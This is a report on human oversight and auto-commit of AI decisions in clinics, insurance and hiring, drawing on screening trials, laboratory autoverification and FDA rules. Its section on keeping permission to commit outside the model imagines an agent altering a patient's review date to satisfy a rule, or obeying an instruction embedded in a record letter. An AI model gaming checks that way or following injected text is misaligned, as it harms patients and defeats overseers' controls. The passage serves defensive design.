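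A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study human review outside the laboratory. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to "screen in", or investigate. From August 2016, a statistical tool gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If it predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, the screen marked the report as a mandatory screen-in, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject it. The county later discovered that the fault had fed the tool wrong inputs, so some scores were too high or too low.

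De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers screened in 66% of the reports that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked as mandatory by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. When social workers investigated the reports with scores that were too low, they opened a case for more than half, compared with 15% for the other reports in that range.

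This is evidence that people can catch a machine's errors in serious work, even when the rules make overriding it harder than agreeing. But the gap between 66% and 57% is modest, and the workers still accepted most of the false mandatory labels. The recalculated score is also only what the tool would have produced without the fault, and the tool could be wrong about a family even when working properly.

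De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest three reasons the workers did as well as they did. The workers had the call itself and could open the county's records, which were still correct when the tool's inputs were wrong. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. The tool also gave them only a number, with no explanation that might have discouraged them from looking further. A clinic could easily give its prescribers similar access to the original information, but fewer of them will have learned to make decisions without the AI as it hires people who have always worked with it.

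Errors at a realistic frequency may also do less damage than planted errors suggest. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists read lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 displayed predictions (2.3%), close to the clinic's rate. The pathologists were less accurate after using it in 32 cases (0.6%), and only 12 of these met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The total is low partly because the AI was seldom wrong, but 12 out of 120 is still a much lower rate than the mammography experiment suggests.

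MASAI, the largest trial in Sánchez's review, is also encouraging. In this Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the usual two readers. Reading workload fell by 44%, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. The trial shows that AI can help a well-run screening programme, but it does not measure d or f, because no group of women had their scans assessed by AI alone.

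### Review in 1.2 seconds

Radiologists in a trial look at the image, but reviewers in practice may not read the case. The health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether it would pay for the tests and procedures on a claim under the listed diagnosis. If not, a Cigna doctor signed the denial. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

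Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple tool for matching billing codes, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also said that no patient was denied care, because the review took place after treatment. Some of this is fair, since a mismatch between two codes may need much less thought than a diagnosis. But a patient who has already had the test may have to pay for it herself, and a doctor cannot even open a file in 1.2 seconds. At that speed, the clinic's prescriber would get through her month's 1,000 requests in 20 minutes. ProPublica's figures do not show how many of the denials were wrong, but doctors signing that quickly can have corrected hardly any of them.

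According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about the software they use to score job applicants. The ICO's report, *Recruitment rewired*, concludes that many employers are probably making decisions about candidates with no meaningful human involvement. Most of these employers thought they were using the scores only to support a manager's decision.

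The report's chapter on *Meaningful human involvement* explains how this happens. In one case study, the software rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can read everyone's answers. She has been trained to review every score, but she starts with the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. So the candidates who most need someone to catch a mistake are the least likely to get a proper review. (A later section covers whether such a glance legally counts as human involvement.) The report also describes a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. At one minute each, a manager would need more than four working weeks to go through them once.

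The ICO's evidence comes from employers who volunteered, and the ICO acknowledges in *Key findings* that it looked at how organisations work and did not study outcomes or actual harm. The evidence therefore shows that managers skipped reviews, but not how many good candidates they lost as a result. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes government research in which 84% of businesses that had adopted AI said they checked its output, and 67% said they did so significantly. The ICO's evidence casts doubt on such self-reports, because most of the recruiting managers could have given the same answer.

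### Green's objection to human oversight rules

Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion from such evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies themselves do harm. A government that wants to use an inaccurate or unfair tool can answer its critics by promising that an official will check every result. The promise makes the tool acceptable without improving it, and the official takes the blame when it fails. Michigan's promise to involve a person in every fraud finding looks like an example.

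De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that reviewers often fail, but argue that designers should make it easier for people to find mistakes, since every statistical model will make some and faults like the one in Allegheny County are always possible. On this view, most of the failures above result from how the review was set up, and d will rise if the manager has fewer candidates to review or the prescriber has better records.

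The two positions are close. Green does not want governments to let algorithms run unsupervised. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works, before the public gets a say on whether to adopt it. Someone who believes that review can be redesigned should be happy to produce that evidence. They disagree about what should happen without it. Green would not let the agency proceed, whereas most oversight rules would let it proceed after adding a reviewer. His argument is stronger when the tool is bad. If an AI is wrong in 30% of cases and its reviewers catch half of those errors, at least 15% of decisions will still be wrong, and the remedy is a better tool or none. His argument is weaker at the clinic's 2% error rate, where the question is whether review is worthwhile.

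### Making review work better

One proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's, but there is little evidence that this helps. All the doctors who used CORA answered first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA disagreed and was wrong. No group saw CORA's answer first, so the doctors might have done worse without this precaution. The 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* describes tested AI as both a first and a second opinion, and doctors using it did better than those with conventional resources either way. General training in slowing down and reconsidering looks no more promising, since *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial in which such training did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

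Hiding the AI's proposal for a random tenth of requests would show what the prescriber decides unaided, and would take about three hours and 20 minutes of her time a month.

Warnings have better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial of 72 doctors trained in using AI. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, and the advice on three of these contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw a note on ChatGPT's accuracy in tests, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the true benefit could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The score covers sound and faulty advice together, so it doesn't show whether the warnings also led doctors to reject good advice. The warnings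 also wouldn't help with the ramipril request if all three other models searched the same incomplete record, because the models would agree that the prescription was fine and the light would be green.

The evidence for caseload limits is mostly indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that links time pressure to over-reliance on automated advice, and the recruiters and Cigna's doctors show how people behave when they have far too much to read. But the doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case and still followed faulty advice, so a sensible limit sets only a minimum standard of review. The clinic's software could block a reviewer from approving more than 60 requests an hour or signing a request she has not opened. This would prevent anything like PxDx, but it would not ensure that she thinks about the requests she opens.

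The clinic could also plant errors. Airport security services do this with X-ray screeners. They add images of weapons to the scans of real bags and tell the screener afterwards whether she noticed. In the clinic, the software would mix false proposals into the queue and block any that the prescriber signed by mistake. The experiments above show that planted errors can measure d, but they do not show that regular tests raise it. Feedback might make the prescriber more alert, but it might also make her distrust the AI in general, which would raise f as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people rely less on a system after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake.

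Even if tests do not improve the prescriber's performance, they are the way to measure it that takes the least work. False overrides are easy to count because they are all among the proposals she changed. With d at 50% and f at 1%, she changes about 20 proposals a month, and a colleague could check them all in an hour. Missed errors are much harder to find because they are among the roughly 980 proposals she accepted, of which only about ten are wrong. A colleague who rechecked 100 of those at random would expect to find one. Reviewing 20 planted errors would take the prescriber an extra 20 minutes a month. If she caught 10 of the 20 after the first month, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 30% and 70%, and the clinic would need about five months of tests to narrow that range to between 40% and 60%.

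## How automatic commitment works, and how its forms differ

A clinic that tests its prescriber may find that her reviews prevent few errors, and let some prescriptions go out without her approval. She could still have a day to stop each prescription, check it after it has gone out, or review only the difficult cases. These are all forms of automatic commitment, but they differ in who can stop an error and whether that person can act before the decision takes effect.

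### Five forms of auto-commit

With a 24-hour review window, the prescriber could catch all 20 of the month's errors before they take effect, but only if she opens the requests that contain them. In a busy week, the requests she doesn't read still go out on time, with any errors they contain, and patients don't complain because nothing was delayed.

The clinic could instead send each prescription immediately and have the prescriber check every one afterwards. This saves none of her 17 hours a month, but patients get their medicines sooner, and nobody waits if she falls behind. If she catches half the errors, as in the earlier example, she catches ten, but the pharmacy may already have handed over the drug by then. A correction two days late is nearly as good as a prompt one for a skin cream, but may not be for a blood thinner.

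A *sampling audit* takes much less time. If the prescriber checks a random 5% of the month's prescriptions, she reads 50 and spends about 50 minutes. On average, her sample contains one of the 20 errors, and the other 19 take effect unnoticed. The audit therefore stops very few errors by itself, but it lets the clinic estimate how often the AI is wrong and withdraw the AI's permission to commit if the error rate rises.

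The clinic could also commit every decision automatically unless something flags the case, such as an overdue blood test or a recent change of dose. The prescriber would handle the flagged requests before any decision on them is committed, and nobody would review the rest. The ramipril request would go through without review because the missing hospital letter raises no flag.

Finally, the clinic could let the AI commit only one outcome. For example, the AI might issue repeat prescriptions but send every proposed refusal to the prescriber. She can then correct any wrongful refusal, but every wrongful approval takes effect.

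| Form | Who can stop an error | When | Errors that nobody is placed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review window | A clinician who opens the case | Before the decision takes effect | Those in cases nobody opens in time |
| Immediate commitment, every case reviewed afterwards | The reviewer | After it takes effect | None, but the correction may come too late |
| Sampling audit | The auditor, in sampled cases | After it takes effect | Those outside the sample |
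| Commitment unless flagged | The reviewer, in flagged cases | Before it takes effect | Those that raise no flag |
| One outcome only | The reviewer, for every other outcome | Before it takes effect | Wrong decisions of the committed kind |

A pharmacist or the patient may still notice an error in any of these designs, but the clinic has not arranged for it. Clinics can also combine the forms, for example by committing only unflagged approvals and auditing a sample of them. (Later sections cover Utah's pilots of AI prescribing and the rules that require a person's approval whatever the design.)

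### What "autonomous" means to the American Medical Association

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the CPT codes that American doctors use to bill for their work. Its *CPT Appendix S* sorts medical software into three categories by its output. *Assistive* software only presents clinically relevant data. *Augmentative* software derives a score or classification from the data. *Autonomous* software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor's involvement. In the clinic, a screen that displays the latest kidney tests would be roughly assistive, a risk score for each request would be augmentative, and a proposal to issue the drug would be autonomous.

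So software can count as autonomous and still need a doctor's approval for everything it proposes. The AMA divides autonomous software into three levels:

- **Level I** recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor has to decide whether to implement it. This is suggest-only.
- **Level II** must allow a "reasonable opportunity" to stop the action before it happens. This is a review window, though the AMA does not say how long it should last.
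- **Level III** starts the action itself and continues unless a doctor intervenes. The AMA expects doctors to oversee it, typically over several interventions, to see whether treatment is meeting its goals. This is immediate commitment with some kind of retrospective review.

A supplier that calls its product "autonomous" in the AMA's sense has therefore not told the clinic whether the product commits anything. Until recently, even the product's level might not have made this clear. In an earlier edition of the appendix, the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025), Level II software "initiates" options and gives the doctor a chance to override them, but the options "may require" the doctor's action to implement. A reader could not tell whether an option would take effect if the doctor did nothing. The AMA's panel tightened the definitions in May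 2026. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the panel has accepted 43 codes classified under the taxonomy, up from one in 2021.

The levels suit software that treats every case alike but are less helpful for routing, which all the systems below use in some form. They also classify the product's output, but a hospital can often run the same product in more than one way.

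### Laboratory results that nobody checks

Hospital laboratories release many results without a specialist reading them first, a practice called *autoverification*. For example, an analyser measures the potassium in a blood sample, and software decides whether the result goes straight to the doctor who ordered the test. Most of this software applies fixed rules and would not count as AI, but it is probably the most developed example of committing decisions automatically unless something flags them.

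*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes the main checks at one laboratory. Staff regularly test the analyser on control samples, and if its performance becomes unstable and they cannot correct it, the system holds back patients' results. It also holds back any result with an instrument flag, such as a warning about a clot, a bubble or too little blood. A range check holds back unusually high or low values. The laboratory set the limits for this check using all its patients' results from 2015 to 2020, then reviewed the limits with hormone specialists. A *delta check* holds back a result that differs too much from the patient's previous one.

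A hospital needs many such rules. *Combined strategy of knowledge-based rule selection and historical data percentile-based range determination* describes a system that Zhongshan Hospital set up in 2012, with 359 rules for 60 tests. The system released a report only if it satisfied every rule. Four of the rules compared the results of different tests. For example, direct bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, so a report that shows more direct than total bilirubin must contain a mistake.

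In *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, a study of blood-clotting tests, 78.86% of 83,699 samples passed over six months in 2017. In the first month, each of the four tests passed between 92% and 94% of the time, but only 78% of samples passed because a sample had to pass all four. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* reports that between 79% and 84% of 47,887 samples passed a test of long-term blood sugar, depending on the version of the rules.

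The blood-sugar study also shows that the choice of threshold can change which results a specialist reviews. HbA1c is measured as a percentage. The laboratory tried stopping any result that had changed by more than 8.5% of its previous value, and separately any that had changed by more than 0.5 percentage points. A patient who went from 8.0% to 8.6% would pass the relative rule, because the rise is only 7.5% of the earlier value, but fail the absolute one. The results of 1,618 patients passed the relative rule but failed the absolute one. Neither these patients nor their doctors are likely to know which rule the laboratory uses.

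Pass rates measure how much review work the rules save, but not how many wrong results they release. In the blood-sugar study, experienced operators checked the samples that one version of the rules had stopped and found the stops correct. This suggests that the version raised few false alarms, but checking stopped samples cannot reveal wrong results that passed. For example, if a nurse swaps the tubes of two healthy patients, both results may satisfy every rule.

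*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time for clinical chemistry* describes a system that sends the specialist each held result along with the rule that stopped it, so she knows where to start looking.

### Slides, retinas and chest X-rays

Machines that read medical images usually commit only normal results automatically and pass the remaining cases to a person. An early example was AutoPap, which analysed cervical smears. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved AutoPap to recheck slides that people had already read. In 1998 the FDA approved a modified version as a primary screener, which could clear a share of the slides without human reading and leave the rest to cytotechnologists, the specialists who screen such slides. The product later became the BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler.

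*Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* contrasts this design with an interactive one, in which a computer directs the cytotechnologist to the parts of a slide that look suspicious. This leaves the decision with her but saves less time per slide, since she has to look at part of every slide.

AutoPap could not process every slide. *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors* reports that a laboratory ran 9,665 specimens through it in 2000 and 2001, and 977 of them (10.1%) did not qualify for scanning. Twelve of those 977 were abnormal. Software that treated slides it could not process as negative would have cleared these 12 women, so a system that automatically commits only one outcome should send the cases it cannot process to a person.

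IDx-DR does similar work for diabetic eye disease. It analyses photographs of the retina taken in a family doctor's office and recommends either seeing an eye specialist or returning later for another screening. The FDA authorised it in 2018, after a trial that compared its results with expert readings. The AMA's 2025 taxonomy also uses retinal imaging as its example of autonomous software. The specialist examines the patients IDx-DR refers and can correct a false alarm. If IDx-DR misses the disease, the patient goes home, and the next chance to find the error may be the next screening.

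ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, clears chest X-rays only when it is highly confident that they are normal. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes an evaluation in which clinicians had judged 37,048 X-rays normal. ChestLink reported 9,821 as normal, equal to 26.5% of that number. It classified 426 X-rays as normal although clinicians had reported an abnormality, and 15 of these disagreements were clinically significant. A hospital using ChestLink would therefore still need radiologists to read most of the normal X-rays.

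Some of the 426 disagreements, however, may have been the clinicians' mistakes. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a study of 1,529 patients in which ChestLink detected abnormal X-rays more often than the radiologists' reports did. But 1,100 of those patients had abnormal X-rays, a far higher share than any service for healthy people would have.

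Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania uses ChestLink in preventive check-ups for employees, drivers and people going to work abroad (AuntMinnieEurope, *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*). The clinic takes 110,000 chest X-rays a year, and patients with clear ones can go home quickly. This seems a sensible place to start, because few of the people being checked have symptoms. ChestLink has European certification for autonomous use, according to its new owner, Sectra (AuntMinnie, *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*).

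### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

The MASAI trial in Sweden, described earlier, used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, as The ASCO Post explains. A trial in Córdoba, Spain, published in March 2026, let AI decide that no radiologist would read a mammogram.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a study in which an AI system, Transpara, gave each of 31,301 women's examinations a risk score from 1 to 10. It automatically classified examinations scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Separately, two radiologists read every examination without AI, so the researchers could compare the two strategies on the same women.

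| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations no radiologist read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy found 30 more cancers with 63.6% less reading, but it also recalled more women who turned out to be healthy. Allegretto writes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a preset margin, whereas OncoDaily reports that it failed this test. OncoDaily is more likely to be right, because the margin was a relative difference of 5% and recalls rose by almost 15%.

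The standard readers found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed. In 11 of these cases, Transpara cleared the examination and no radiologist looked at it. Nine of those 11 were in tomosynthesis examinations, which build a three-dimensional picture of the breast. The other 13 cancers were in examinations that two radiologists read with the AI's help.

Those 11 are 5.6% of the cancers the standard strategy found. A study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations in Norway's screening programme suggests a smaller loss. It estimated that AI could remove about 70% of human reading and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening (reported in Yao and Chae, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*). But the study applied the AI to past examinations and did not test what happens when a programme relies on it.

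*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published up to 2025, concludes that nobody has produced the evidence needed to let AI replace the radiologist. It estimates the accuracy of AI working alone at about 0.89 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but gives a likely range of 0.73 to 0.96 for a new programme. The Córdoba trial partly answers this objection because it tested a strategy that left some examinations unread by radiologists, and it found more cancers. But the trial covered only one screening unit and one product, and accuracy elsewhere could be near the bottom of that range.

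### Skin lesions in the NHS

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses photographs of moles and other skin lesions from patients whose GPs suspect cancer. NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, describes two ways to run it in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). In automatic use, patients whose lesions DERM labels benign leave the urgent pathway and receive the result with advice on what to watch for. A dermatologist reviews everyone else. The other way adds a "second read", in which a clinician also checks the cases DERM labels benign.

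NICE allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while more evidence is collected, and wants a clinician to review the results of people with black or brown skin, who are scarce in the existing data. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* suggests that hospitals consider starting with a second read, then move to automatic use once they are confident in how the service runs. NHS England expects DERM to discharge around 30% of cases.

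Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital trust in north-west England. DERM sent 711 lesions to a face-to-face appointment with no human check, but a dermatologist reviewed every discharge it proposed. This is the reverse of NICE's automatic design, which automates the discharges and keeps a person for the referrals.

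The reviewer received 519 cases, 208 of which had images unsuitable for DERM. Of the other 311, she discharged 231 and sent 80 to a clinic. Four of the 80 had cancer in a lesion DERM had labelled benign: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread. Automatic use of DERM would have discharged all four. But to find them, the reviewer also had to send 76 patients without such a cancer to an appointment, at a time when the NHS is short of dermatologists.

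DERM also labelled three cancers as probable actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch of sun-damaged skin. One was an invasive melanoma. All three patients saw a dermatologist because the trust treats this label as a reason for an appointment. Earnshaw and colleagues warn that a trust that gave such patients low priority might see them only after a long delay. The same AI output would then have done much more harm.

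They conclude that removing human review may be premature, which is reasonable given four missed cancers in three months at one trust. DERM detected 95.3% of the cancers confirmed by biopsy, while the dermatologists' first-choice diagnosis was cancer in 88.5%. But the conclusion depends on what the reviewer would otherwise do. If second reads took hours away from urgent appointments, other patients with cancer would wait longer.

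### Errors nobody looks for

The studies of ChestLink, Transpara and DERM each give a count of serious misses among the cases the AI cleared or proposed to clear.

| System | Cases cleared | Serious misses | Misses per 1,000 | How researchers learned of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestLink | 9,821 | 15 | 1.5 | Clinicians had reported on the same X-rays |
| Transpara in Córdoba | 19,917 | 11 | 0.6 | Two radiologists read every examination |
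| DERM at the NHS trust | 311 | 4 | 12.9 | A dermatologist reviewed proposed discharges |

DERM's rate looks much worse, but its patients had already been referred for suspected skin cancer. According to NICE, about 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer, whereas the two strategies in Córdoba together found cancer in 0.8% of women. An AI that clears cases from a sicker group will miss more disease even if it is equally good at detecting it.

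The last column is more troubling. These counts exist only because people also read the cases. Once a hospital commits the AI's decisions automatically, it no longer has the human readings that revealed the misses. The 11 women in Córdoba would have received a normal result, and neither they nor the screening unit would have had any reason to question it.

Complaints reveal few wrongful approvals, because they come mostly from people the AI turned down. A patient who is refused her tablets phones the clinic the same day. The ramipril patient asked for a prescription and got one, so from her point of view the service worked. If the clinic judged its AI by complaints, it would conclude that nearly all the errors were wrongful refusals and might make the AI more likely to approve requests.

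Sampling audits help when errors are common, but much less when they are rare. At the Córdoba rate, a radiologist would have to reread about 1,800 cleared mammograms to find one missed cancer. A better method for rare errors is to follow patients and count the cancers that are diagnosed between screenings, as in the MASAI trial. The Córdoba trial could not compare its two strategies this way, because it applied both to every woman.

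Follow-up has gaps too. In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023) evaluated DERM in 14,500 cases at two NHS hospitals, but calculated its accuracy from the 8,571 lesions with a confirmed outcome. Some of the researchers worked for Skin Analytics. In a critical commentary, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) raised the problem of attrition bias, the distortion that arises when the people missing from the data differ from those who remain. The DERM team accepted in its *Response* that this point was partly correct, but denied that it substantially undermined the results and cited later figures from about 30,000 lesions at 11 NHS sites. The larger number is reassuring only if those sites also trace the patients whom DERM sent home.

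### One fault repeated across many cases

If two services each make 240 errors in 12,000 requests over a year, an annual report would show the same 2% error rate for both. But one might make 20 errors every month, while the other makes none for 11 months and 240 in the twelfth, after something breaks.

Suppose the link that brings blood results into the clinic's records fails, and the AI takes the lack of new results to mean that nothing is wrong. It could then wrongly approve any request that depends on a recent kidney test. A prescriber approving each case might miss the first few errors, but would have a chance to notice that no patient had a new result. With auto-commit, sixty prescriptions could go out without anyone having that chance. The Allegheny County hotline workers described earlier could catch some of the tool's faulty scores only because they still reviewed each case.

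Checking individual cases is unlikely to catch this kind of fault, since each prescription may look normal by itself. Laboratories protect themselves better by running control samples, which test the analyser rather than the patient. The clinic could do the same by running 20 invented requests with known answers through the service every morning, and switching to suggest-only if any answer is wrong. The test requests need to use the same data links as real ones, because tests that bypassed those links would have missed the Friday failure.

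It could also monitor its totals. If the AI normally refers 40 requests a week to a clinician and refers only five this week, something has probably changed, even if nobody can find fault with any individual decision. Such alarms need not be frequent. In the study of clotting tests, no sample failed the control check in six months.

If a supplier releases a new version of its software that is worse at assessing one kind of lesion, every hospital that installs it will make the same mistake. Human reviewers differ in what they overlook, so one reviewer's lapse doesn't affect every hospital. DERM's algorithm is fixed, meaning it doesn't update itself, but Skin Analytics replaced one version with another during the evaluation by Thomas and colleagues. Hospitals can reduce the risk by installing an update at a few sites first.

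### Effects that spread before anyone reverses them

A decision is easy to reverse until something else depends on it. The wrong ramipril prescription affects both the patient and her record, which now shows that the clinic issued ramipril this month. In next month's analysis, that entry may count as evidence that she still takes it. If she goes into hospital, staff there may copy the drug onto their own list. A prescriber who finds the letter a week later has to correct each of these entries, because cancelling the prescription doesn't change them.

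Speed is one of the main reasons to automate, but it also leaves less time to catch an error before someone acts on it. If a laboratory releases a wrong potassium result within seconds, an emergency doctor may treat the patient based on it before a specialist has reviewed the result. Michigan's unemployment agency could repay the money it took because of wrong fraud findings, but that would not undo a missed rent payment.

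A review window works well here if it covers the period before other people act. Delaying a routine repeat prescription by 24 hours matters very little to a patient who still has a week's tablets. The clinic should also record where each decision went, including the pharmacy, the patient's record and any letter that mentions it, so that staff can send corrections to the same places without guessing who relied on the error.

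### Why permission to commit belongs outside the model

Each form of auto-commit is a set of limits on what the AI may put into effect. If the clinic writes those limits into the AI's instructions, such as "send only repeat prescriptions with an up-to-date blood test," the limits depend on the same system whose mistakes they are meant to contain. The model can misread an instruction or misjudge whether it applies.

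Some laboratories separate checking reports from releasing them. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* describes a system in which one process applies the rules and marks each report green or red, and a second process sends out the green reports. Staff can therefore change or switch off the release process without touching the checking process.

The separation matters more when the AI is an *agent*, which carries out a task by operating other software. The clinic's agent might have a login that lets it read and edit records, message patients and send prescriptions. If its task is to clear the day's requests and a patient's medication review is overdue, it could leave the request for a prescriber. It could also change the review date so that the request meets the rule, which would complete the task. Or it might read "please issue three months'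 supply" in a letter in the patient's record and follow that as an instruction. The outcome would be equally bad whether the cause was a misunderstanding, a badly chosen goal or an outsider's trick.

A safer design gives the signing credentials to a small, separate program with fixed rules. The agent submits a proposal, and the program looks up the facts in the clinic's database instead of relying on the agent for them. If the drug is on the permitted list, the dose has not changed, the blood test is in date and no flag applies, the program signs and sends the prescription. Otherwise it puts the proposal in the prescriber's queue.

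This works only if the agent cannot bypass it. The agent must not be able to edit the review dates, test results or drug list that the program checks, or the program's rules and log. It should not choose which of its own decisions are audited or how long the review window lasts. The clinic also has to consider every action that has an effect, not only the one labelled "send". For example, an agent that cannot sign a prescription can still change a patient's treatment if it can text her to stop taking her tablets.

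The separate program can also limit the damage from a repeated fault, for example by refusing to send more than 60 prescriptions a day, or more than ten for any one drug, until a person has checked. It also needs an off switch that returns the service to suggest-only. The clinic has to keep enough prescribers to handle the queue when the AI is switched off, because a manager will hesitate to use the switch knowing that nobody is available to take over.

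None of this would stop the ramipril prescription, because the program checks the same record, and the letter is missing from it. But it would limit the error to 28 days of a drug the patient has taken before, at a dose a prescriber once chose for her.

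## When the law treats a system as decision support

An AI system that only advises a professional usually faces lighter rules than one that acts without her. If a prescriber makes the decision herself, she already answers for it to her regulator and the courts, so the software she consulted needs less regulation. That reasoning fails if she signs whatever the AI proposes. Regulators therefore ask whether the professional could have reached a different answer, and some also ask whether she considered the case at all.

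The legal consequences of counting as decision support vary by country. In the United States, this status helps determine whether clinical software is a medical device, which may need FDA permission before sale. In British and European data protection law, it determines whether a decision is "solely automated", which gives the person affected extra rights and can make the decision unlawful. The same service can count as decision support under one of these tests but not the other.

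### The American test for clinical software

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, exempts software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
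3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables her to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

The FDA set out its reading of the criteria on 29 January 2026 in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that does not bind developers or the agency. Under the first criterion, exempt software may use a potassium result from a patient's record, which counts as medical information, but software that calculates the potassium level from the analyser's signal is a device. Similarly, a single glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. This distinction fits the idea of independent review quite well, because a doctor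 knows what a potassium level of 4.0 means but can learn little from the raw signal.

Software meets the third criterion if it offers options, such as a list of treatments, even if it ranks them. It does not if it gives a single specific answer, because the FDA regards that as directing the doctor's judgment. This would regulate a lot of harmless software as devices, since sometimes only one option is clinically appropriate. In those cases, the FDA says it will exercise *enforcement discretion* if the software meets the other criteria. The software is still legally a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against it.

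For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state in plain language what the software is for, which data it needs, how they built and tested it, and how well it performed. For each patient, the software should also show the information behind the recommendation and any gaps, such as a missing test result. The FDA excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions even if it provides all this information, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning and because people under time pressure are more prone to automation bias.

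The guidance includes pairs of examples that show how far the enforcement discretion extends. One program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from her weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The FDA would not enforce its device requirements for this program. But if the program predicted an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it as a device. Both versions might use the same data, but a doctor has much less time to question a prediction that her patient may have a heart attack by tomorrow. The FDA would also regulate a version that used genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation, even if the doctor had a week to review the prediction.

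In another pair of examples, closer to the clinic's work, a program recommends one particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. This program also falls under the enforcement discretion, but a version that adds an analysis of spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection does not. Both versions might recommend the same antibiotic. The doctor can weigh every input to the simpler version herself, but she has to trust the other version's reading of the spectrum.

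This policy is awkward to apply because whether only one option is appropriate depends on the patient, but a developer has to know whether its software is exempt before anyone uses it. The FDA partly addresses this by allowing a diagnostic program to give several possibilities for most patients and a single one when the alternatives are highly improbable. A program that always gives one answer will be harder to defend as exempt.

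The four criteria also concern the software's *intended* use. If doctors at one hospital approve every recommendation unread, that does not by itself turn the software into a device. The American test therefore covers whether a doctor could review the basis for a recommendation. It is up to her employer, her licensing board and the courts to check whether she did.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

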